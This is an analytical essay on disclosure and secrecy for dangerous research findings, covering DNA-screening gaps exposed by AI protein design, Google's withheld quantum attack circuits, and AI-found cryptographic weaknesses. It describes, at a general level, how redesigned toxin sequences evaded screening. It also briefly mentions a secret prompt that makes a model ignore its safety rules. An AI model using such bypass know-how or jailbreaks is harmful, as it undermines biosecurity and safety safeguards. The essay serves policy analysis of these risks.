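In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on this problem, adopted a policy of non-disclosure by default. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. One aim was to let researchers pursue ideas without worrying at each step whether they would be safe to share. The policy reversed the usual presumption in science that results should be published.

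Whether the harm is serious enough depends on forecasts about AI. In 2019, Hagendorff described discussions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, as often far-fetched, which is much harder to say now. His objection to restricting foundational research has held up better, because a new training method may help with medicine as well as weapons.

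MIRI's silence may also have done little to slow progress. Much larger laboratories were working on AI and publishing their results, so MIRI could make a difference only by withholding ideas the others lacked. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had any such ideas. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had kept private had largely failed, but other researchers lacked the details they needed to learn from the failure.

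Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term. In the longer term, he thought sharing source code and scientific results could make the race between developers so close that anyone who paused for safety would fall behind. Openness about safety techniques and developers' goals looked beneficial to him over both periods. These distinctions are more useful than a single rule for all AI research, but the categories overlap. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then made chatbots much more useful.

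The large AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, and their reasons are often commercial as well as ethical. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, data and training methods, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, to protect its competitive position.

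A six-month embargo by a company resembles responsible disclosure only in its timing, because nobody outside the company is using the delay to prepare a fix. The embargo may still slow the race slightly if competitors need the ideas, but it also leaves the public more dependent on what each company chooses to reveal about its own systems.

Outsiders can partly judge a company's motives by what else it publishes. If it keeps its training methods private but reports its safety techniques and its models' failures, it is roughly following Bostrom's distinction, even if it also profits from the secrecy. If it advertises what its models can do and hides their failures, safety is probably not its main reason for secrecy.

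## Publishing only part of a result

A company that reports its models' failures but keeps its training methods private has published part of what it knows. Academic researchers can do something similar by leaving out code, data or some of the details. Whether this reduces misuse depends on what they leave out and who could reconstruct it.

### From an idea to a finished product

The table lists seven things that authors can release, roughly in order of how little skill a reader needs to use them.

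| What the authors release | Who gains the ability to misuse it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The bare fact that something is possible | Strong groups that had not thought it worth trying | Google's quantum circuits, described below |
| A paper explaining the method | Researchers who would not have had the idea | OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2 |
| Pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers | Good programmers who could not work out the details from the paper | Pluribus |
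| The data | Groups that can train a model but lack the material | OpenWebText |
| A trained model | People who can run a model but cannot afford to train one | GPT-4chan |
| Working code | People who can run a program but could not write it | The exploit for Microsoft's Exchange server |
| A finished product | Almost anyone | DeepNude |

The order can change depending on the data. For example, a hospital's private records may be more dangerous to release than any program, because another group could write the program but could not collect the records. The staged release of GPT-2 does not fit the table either, since OpenAI released a complete model at every step and changed only its size.

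Each step usually adds more potential misusers than the one before, but it also makes the work easier to check. A reader with the code might discover in an afternoon that a method doesn't work as described, which may take months if they have to rebuild it from the paper alone.

The developers of the poker program Pluribus published pseudocode but not the program itself, so someone who wanted to cheat at online poker could not simply download and run it. This was a sensible precaution because a skilled programmer could rebuild Pluribus from the pseudocode, but most people tempted to cheat at poker could not. It would work only until someone wrote and released their own version, as two students did with GPT-2. Publishing only pseudocode would also be a poor precaution for a method of attacking military systems, because the governments most likely to use the method employ programmers who could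 implement it.

### A fix for DNA screening

In one case, researchers found a serious weakness in the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order, got it largely fixed, and then published only part of the details. The software checks whether an order contains a sequence linked to a toxin or a dangerous pathogen, mostly by comparing it with sequences already known to be dangerous. AI tools for designing proteins can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what it does, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence. A rewritten toxin might look unfamiliar to the software and still be poisonous.

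Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this on computers in late 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Wittmann and colleagues report in the summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that thousands of rewritten sequences got past the screening.

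Between the test and the paper, the researchers followed computer security practice. They told the heads of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, as well as experts in federal agencies and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which works on screening, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

Jake Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom the group could safely tell. They decided to include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. If people are already in the room, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This applies counterfactual possession to individuals, since these people could have found most of what they were told for themselves.

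The partners worked confidentially for ten months on tests and fixes. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some of the tools could not reliably detect the rewritten sequences at first. After the repairs, the tools caught an average of 97% of the sequences that computer models rated as more likely to work. Because 97% is an average, the share a supplier still misses depends on which tool it uses.

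The figure also relies on predictions about which proteins would work. A later laboratory experiment with harmless proteins was somewhat reassuring, as it suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that keeps its function but looks different enough to evade the updated software.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four of the updated tools a harder test that provided much less of each sequence. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better. The repair may not last, because software that compares sequences will no longer catch dangerous proteins if design tools learn to make working ones that barely resemble known proteins. Software that predicts what a sequence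 does might catch them, but nobody has a version ready for use.

The fix was made in the software of companies that sell DNA, not in the AI models. Some of the design tools are open source, so nobody can recall the copies people already have, but a person who has designed a protein on a computer normally needs DNA to make it. A researcher who had looked for a patch only in the models would have found none. Voice cloning has no comparable checkpoint, because a fraudster can use a cloned voice over any phone line.

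### Restricting access to the details

Even after the repairs, the group did not want to publish everything, because details of how the screening had failed could still help an attacker. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

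The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Science rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The group then arranged for IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to hold the sensitive data and code. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

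The scheme allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the money would not run out. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for the data from their 2026 study.

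Releasing the files only to readers approved by a committee allows for replication better than leaving the details out, because other scientists can still check the work. Approval takes longer than a download, though, and a capable researcher without a recognised institution may find it harder to persuade the committee. An approved reader could also leak the files. The restrictions mainly keep the details from people who could use them but not produce them, and probably do little against experts who could repeat the experiment in a few hours.

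### Google's quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team tried to withhold much more. It announced that it had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. It published a mathematical proof that the method existed, but not the method itself.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a kind of addition that combines two points on a curve to give a third. A user picks a secret number k and publishes the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. The system is secure as long as nobody can work back from the published point to k. A large enough quantum computer could do so using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Its operator could then forge the digital signatures that authorise payments in Bitcoin and Ethereum, and those that protect many websites and software updates.

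Nobody has such a computer, so researchers estimate how large it would need to be. They design a quantum circuit, which is the list of operations the computer would carry out, and count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

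Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes, if it had done half the work in advance.

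The fix is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. But the move is slow, and some assets cannot be moved. Up to 2.3 million bitcoin may be both vulnerable and dormant, often because the owners have lost the keys needed to move them.

Babbush and colleagues decided that publishing the details of improved attacks was no longer prudent. They still published their estimates of the resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate these may put off preparing. They pointed out that coordinated disclosure already allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose their results the same way.

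Publishing the estimates without evidence would have caused a different problem, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and even a false claim that someone can break them could do damage. The team therefore had to convince people who had no reason to trust them.

### How the proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a person can prove that they ran a program that adds two secret numbers and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Software turns every step of the program into mathematical relations and produces a short string of characters as the proof. Anyone can check the string quickly, and faking one for a run that never happened should be practically impossible.

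In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit and the program was a simulator that tested it. The program published a hash of the circuit, which committed the team to that design. It then used the circuit to generate 9,024 random-looking tests, so that the team could not simply pick easy ones. For each test, the program simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer and checked that the circuit added two points correctly. It also checked that the circuit stayed within the stated limits on qubits and gates.

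A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, which is less than one in 10³⁹. A circuit that is wrong less often might pass, but that hardly matters, because an error rate of 1% would make the whole attack fail at most 1% of the time.

The proof covered only the addition of two points, which the full attack repeats 28 times. For the faster circuit, each addition takes at most 2,100,000 Toffoli gates, plus 196,608 for looking up values in tables. The total is at most 28 × 2,296,608, or about 64 million, which is within the 70 million the team announced.

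The proof did reveal two facts about the general approach, but recent papers on the subject had all used the same techniques. Babbush and colleagues also noted the irony that a large quantum computer could forge their proof, because it relied on elliptic curves.

Some cryptographers were uneasy. Simon (2026) opened a public discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, by saying that he usually doubted attacks whose authors withheld the details. Marin Ivezic replied that, for this kind of claim, the proof was arguably stronger than peer review. Jeffrey Burdges called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz" and saw no need for secrecy, because a well-funded attacker could always hire people who would eventually reproduce the result.

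### A forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's. It passed Google's original check and listed the circuit as having 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than Google's smaller one, and no Toffoli gates, when the circuit actually used almost six million of those gates.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the forgery exploited bugs in the simulator. Each operation in a circuit has a number that identifies its type, and the simulator did not check that the number was valid. A carefully chosen invalid number made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The simulator also let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output. The circuit could then erase information in a way that a quantum computer cannot, which made it much easier to design.

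The proof was mathematically sound, but it guaranteed only that the program had run, not that the program was correct. To trust the result, readers had to trust the programmers as well as the quantum physicists. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues submitted a corrected version on April 15. Their circuits had not changed, and the bugs did not affect their scientific claims.

Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it. If the checking code had also been secret, someone else might have used the same bugs to announce a false breakthrough and start a panic.

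### The secret lasts two months

On June 1, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the University of Rennes in France, posted comparable circuits in a preprint, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He explained the design in full and published his code. He wrote that he was following the earlier practice of making such results reproducible, and did not discuss the arguments for secrecy.

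He had found the main idea in a paper that the Google team had published four months before the announcement. The paper was about a different quantum algorithm, but it described a way to use fewer qubits for the kind of multiplication that takes the most resources when adding two points. The method runs Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors, records the choices the algorithm makes, and replays them later on other numbers.

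Craig Gidney, the member of the Google team who had found the more efficient attack, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explained that he had originally wanted to publish everything, but others questioned whether that was wise, and the proof was a compromise. The team knew that its earlier papers revealed the secret and did not expect it to last the year. Gidney gave three reasons why publishing only the proof would fail even without such a clue.

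The first risk is that announcing a solution and refusing to share it makes people curious. Quantum computing is such a small field that the publicity could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. The second risk is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The third risk is coercion, since the proof shows criminals and governments exactly who knows the secret. That would matter most once somebody had a quantum computer able to use it.

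He concluded that the benefits were negligible and the costs were many: "We should just publish openly."

Later events support his point about attention. Gidney mentioned that people were setting up a contest as a direct result of the paper. More than 100 people and their AI agents built on each other's entries in ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to design circuits for the same calculation. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation helped to organise it, although he had co-written Google's paper.

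Entries competed on the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Google's faster circuit scores about 2.99 billion. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry had reached 1.50 billion by July 26, about half the score of Google's circuit.

The comparison somewhat overstates the contest's results. The rules allowed a simpler kind of circuit than a real attack needs, although a version adapted for an attack still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. Some entries also make mistakes on a small share of inputs, and their designers could try variations until the automatic tests happened to miss those mistakes.

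Progress continued after July. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), a September preprint, describes a circuit with 49 fewer qubits than the limit for Google's faster circuit and about 45% less counted work. (Google published upper limits, so its actual circuits may be somewhat better than these comparisons suggest.)

### What two months were worth

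The two-month delay probably protected nobody. No attacker had a machine that could run Google's circuits, which need tens of millions of operations. Ivezic estimated that the longest error-corrected calculation on any quantum computer so far was about 10,000 operations. Defenders could not do much in that time either. Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, and two months is about 4% of the time from the announcement to the end of that year.

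Keeping the circuits secret could have been valuable if the secret had lasted until such a machine existed. A less expert group that obtained one might then have needed a larger machine, or more time, to carry out the attack. The secret would probably have had to last for years, since Gidney thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a machine within a few years, though he put the chance above 10%.

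The announcement may have done more good than the delay, because people learned from it that the attack needed fewer resources than they had thought. But full publication in March would have given the same warning and let other researchers check the circuits directly. Publishing the proof was clearly better than publishing nothing, but it is hard to see from what happened that it had any advantage over full publication.

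This is only one case, and the team's earlier papers gave away an unusual amount. A team whose earlier papers contained no clue might have kept its secret longer. The best contest entries at the end of July used the same record-and-replay idea, so they do not show how soon others would have caught up without that idea. Still, the case gives anyone planning to withhold a method a reason to reread their own publications first.

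Trail of Bits also objected that, although a proof of this kind can show people they need to patch, it does not replace later disclosure. Babbush and colleagues set no date for releasing their circuits.

The DNA screening group kept the problem quiet while a few companies prepared the fix, and went public only once the fix was in use. Google, by contrast, announced its result when almost everyone still had to act. It had little choice, because it could not privately warn everybody who owns cryptocurrency.

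### Whether the method would work in machine learning

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can check, such as "This circuit adds points correctly and uses at most 1,175 qubits." A program can't check "This voice would fool a finance director," because the answer depends on people. Many of the dangers that are hardest to patch also depend on how people respond.

Some machine learning claims could be proved this way, such as the claim that a secret piece of text makes a particular open model ignore its safety rules in 90% of tests. But the proof could require a lot of computation. Google's proof already covered billions of processor steps, and a language model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. The proof would also need an automatic way to judge the model's answers, and a researcher could exploit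 errors in it, as Trail of Bits exploited errors in the simulator.

Researchers can often convince others of a result more simply than with a proof. The researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat its training data could show OpenAI the output. Someone with a fast factoring algorithm could solve public challenges, as Chiodo and colleagues suggested. A proof is most useful when a demonstration would reveal the method, or when a demonstration is impossible, for example because it would need a quantum computer that nobody has built.

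Some of Gidney's reasons are weaker in machine learning and others may be stronger. The field is already large, so an announcement would probably not multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred, though it could still direct many of them to it. Knowing that something is possible may matter more than before, because AI agents can now do much of the searching. ECDSA.Fail suited agents well because a program scored every attempt under clear rules. Long and colleagues caution that the contest had no comparison group without agents, so it cannot show how much they contributed. But a claim precise enough for a zero-knowledge proof can be scored automatically in the same way, and publishing the proof gives everyone else a target to beat. This is a particular problem for AI laboratories that withhold findings, as some did in 2026, because their competitors have similar agents and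 plenty of computing power.

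## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI companies' models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. The companies had to decide whom to tell, and when and how much to publish. Chiodo and Clifton put a similar question to mathematicians about a fast factoring algorithm, though none of the findings the companies published is a fast way to factorise large numbers. The companies handled three sets of findings quite differently.

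| Finding | Who heard first | Publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Its designers, in June | In full on July 28 | The designers withdrew the scheme |
| A theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two new standards | Outside cryptographers and the US government, in draft | In full on November 30 | None needed yet |
| Weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | The US government | Warnings on December 2 and 5, with no date for the methods | Replacing the cryptography |

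### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was not yet in use. It was one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* shows.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a scheme that experts had already reviewed for two years. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The model's supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management.

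HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key is roughly a disguised description of a simple lattice, and the secret key removes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether this was possible. Mythos found such a symmetry. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

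For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack remained impractical against larger versions. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, according to The Hacker News' *claude ai just cracked post quantum* (2026), and a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about ten million years. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates its effect, since the exponents in these estimates fall by about 41% and 28%.

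In theory, the designers could have repaired HAWK by doubling the size of its keys. But the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency, and Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that larger keys would reduce it. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, which gave them at least four weeks to consider it before July 28, when Anthropic published it with demonstration code and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026).

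Disclosure was an easy decision here because the scheme had no users to protect, and withdrawing it wasted only its designers' work. NIST also wants people to attack the candidates, and Liu (2025) had encouraged this on the agency's behalf in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have approved a signature scheme that was weaker than it looked.

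Anthropic's other main result that day was an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks, but still far too slow to use. Mythos developed it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A false claim about AES could cause a lot of alarm, so some delay before publication is spent on checking even when no one wants secrecy.

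In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found an attack with immediate real-world impact, and said the answer would require input from academia, government and industry.

### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are two of NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on an encryption key and ML-DSA to sign messages. Both rely on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern allows smaller keys than unstructured lattices do but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

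On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that cryptographers rely on.

A method like this can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless against real keys. For example, if one method takes n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n and another takes 2^(n/10), the first is slower at n = 256 (2⁶⁴ steps against about 2²⁶) but faster at n = 4,096 (2¹⁴⁴ against about 2⁴¹⁰). These formulas are invented, but the published algorithm is likewise faster than known methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

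The attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and the observable universe does not contain enough atoms to build such a machine. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the result was no cause for panic about systems such as banking. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas was more worried, because AI is advancing so quickly that a theoretical weakness may become practical.

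Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest methods available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Publishing these findings helps standards bodies decide what to approve next, even when there is nothing to patch.

Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. More than 20 cryptographers then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published an assessment the same evening as the papers. The group found that the attack fell far short of breaking current standards.

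Elliot Glazer, quoted in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, wrote that the main paper "didn't need this failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'" and that everyone who kept it secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. A few weeks of secrecy protects nobody from an attack that cannot threaten anyone for decades, if ever, and no vendor was using the time to prepare a fix.

The delay was useful for checking the work. Anthropic said it had tested whether the attack could be extended to widely used systems and found that it could not. Publishing before knowing that would have been reckless. The outside review also gave readers an independent assessment as soon as the papers appeared. But the review could probably have been more open. Once Anthropic knew that the result was only theoretical, it could have announced the topic and said when the papers would come out. Glazer's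 objection is strongest for any delay after that point.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The NSA sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive systems and also breaks other countries' codes. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

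Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement confirming this. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

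Neither the companies nor the government has said which algorithms are affected or how much weaker they are. Outsiders have no proof to check, unlike the cryptographers who examined Google's zero-knowledge proof in March. Outsiders also cannot tell how promptly the companies reported the problem or how long the embargo has lasted, because the dates are secret.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but added that there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Axios reported that the companies have not broken any encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), an article on the politically partisan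 site Freedom Bunker.

The NSA told the operators of national security systems that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present a "significant threat". But on the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

Both statements can be true, because an attack can be significant without being immediate and widespread. It might need so much computing power that only a rich government could use it, or several more years of work. The first statement also covers AI and quantum computing together, while the second covers only AI.

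The audiences differ too. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that national security systems include military command and intelligence networks. Their operators must consider attackers with enormous budgets, and their secrets may need to last for decades. A threat that is serious for them may be remote for an online shop. Still, the agencies' wording does not rule out an attack that is possible now against a few valuable targets. The companies went slightly further by saying that the weaknesses "aren’t an immediate threat to the public".

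### Migration in place of a patch

A programmer can correct faulty code without changing the encryption method it implements. The NSA's warning, however, concerned a weakness in the mathematics, which every correct copy of the program shares. Larger keys sometimes help, as they could have with HAWK, but users cannot judge whether they would help here without knowing the attack. The companies and the government instead recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

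Websites can make much of the move to post-quantum cryptography through software updates. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said in early December that post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. That figure doesn't cover digital signatures, which have to change separately. The browser and the website must both support a new method before they can use it.

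A large organisation first has to find everywhere it uses cryptography, which may include old databases, door locks and equipment from suppliers that no longer exist. It then has to decide the order of replacement, test the replacements and keep everything working in the meantime. The official timetables therefore run for years.

| Who is moving | Target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
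| New US national security systems | Quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027 |
| Older US national security systems that cannot run the new methods | Phased out by 2030 |
| US military | High-impact systems by 2030 and the rest by 2031 |
| Large UK organisations | A plan by 2028 and completion by 2035 |

The military dates come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, and the British ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. An executive order in June moved the deadline for US federal agencies in general from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) covers planning for federal systems not used for national security.

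OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the date for migrating their own systems, which they had expected to take several more years. Their decision is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because migrating faster costs them money. It also suggests that a modern technology company can move quickly if it wants to, though a hospital with twenty-year-old scanners may not be able to.

Some hardware cannot make the move at all. When a device starts up, it typically checks a digital signature on its firmware, the basic software that controls it. The information needed for this check is often built permanently into a chip, called a hardware root of trust, so that attackers cannot change it, but this also prevents the manufacturer from changing it. If someone learns to forge the signatures, the device may accept malicious firmware, and an update may not be able to fix the check.

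The NSA warned that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). It told operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary. Meanwhile, they should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. These precautions are useful but do not remove the weakness, and devices that must communicate externally are hard to isolate.

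Migration also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a clinic sends a patient's records in 2026 and moves to post-quantum encryption in 2028, it cannot re-encrypt copies that an attacker made in 2026, which are still protected only by the older, weaker encryption. Migration helps more with signatures, because a forger gains much less from producing the old kind once devices stop accepting it.

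A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why migration can be urgent even when an attack is many years away. Some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret plus the number of years the migration will take is greater than the number of years until an attack becomes possible. For example, if the migration takes four years, records that must stay secret for ten are at risk from an attack less than 14 years away.

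The lattice papers complicated this advice because they weakened confidence in some of the methods people were moving to. Anyone who read only about these papers might have decided to delay the move. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the review group, warned against this because organisations that stopped moving would stay on methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

The review group instead recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also recommended designing systems so that a broken method is easy to replace. Such designs would not help with this migration, but they could make the next one more like installing a patch.

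### How long the methods could stay secret

The companies have stronger reasons for secrecy here than in the lattice case. Many people depend on the affected cryptography, and users need time to adopt the existing remedy. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately but would help defenders only a little, because most defenders only need to know that they should migrate.

Nobody knows whether the methods will stay secret long enough. If there is a 20% chance each year that another group finds them and uses or publishes them, the chance that they stay secret for the four years to the end of 2030 is about 41%. At 50% a year, it is about 6%. These yearly chances are invented for illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within the same few months. If they found the same ones, other laboratories with similar models could probably find them too. The joint statement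 has no information on whether the two companies' findings were the same.

CBS News noted that hackers could also steal new code-breaking algorithms from the laboratories that discover them. According to Axios, intelligence officials fear that China could do so. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Withholding the methods could be worthwhile even if they stayed secret for only a year or two. More systems move to the new standards each month, so a later leak would do less harm. But that benefit depends on the warning persuading people to move. A company that hears only of an unspecified weakness in some cryptography may put off an expensive migration, particularly if the government also says there is no immediate and widespread threat.

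### How much to tell

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to having to base security decisions on "whisper networks". He said that the cryptography used by Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm transactions, was "no longer comfortably safe", according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). He argued that as long as the network stays on its current cryptography, its users have to trust that the laboratories are not hiding attacks from them.

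Some large companies know more than he does. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal," according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. He said he could not yet give all the details. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because it can protect a large part of the internet quickly. Systems that depend more on open decisions are harder to include in an embargo. Ethereum, for example, has no owner to brief, and anyone can read its developers' public discussions.

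As a compromise between silence and full publication, the companies could name the affected algorithms and say roughly how much the attack weakens them without explaining how it works. In a hypothetical case, an attack that cut the work of finding a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁰ would give users years to respond, while one that cut it to 2⁶⁰ would be an emergency. Users could then judge what to replace first, and cryptocurrency holders would not have to guess how serious the attack is.

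This would also help attackers to some extent, as Google's experience with its quantum circuits suggests. But attackers already know from the government's notices that there is something to find. Naming the algorithms would narrow their search, and how much that matters depends on how many candidates there are. Attackers may also be able to identify the algorithms by watching which methods the briefed companies replace first.

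The case for publishing at least the size of the effect therefore seems stronger than the case for naming the algorithms, although the size would be less useful without the names. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the companies have not explained what danger they see in publishing either. They may have good reasons that they cannot give without revealing too much.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group made a broader request: that AI laboratories tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. If a laboratory has spent a million dollars running a model that failed to break a proposed standard, that is a reason to trust the standard a little more, but at present only the laboratory knows about the attempt.

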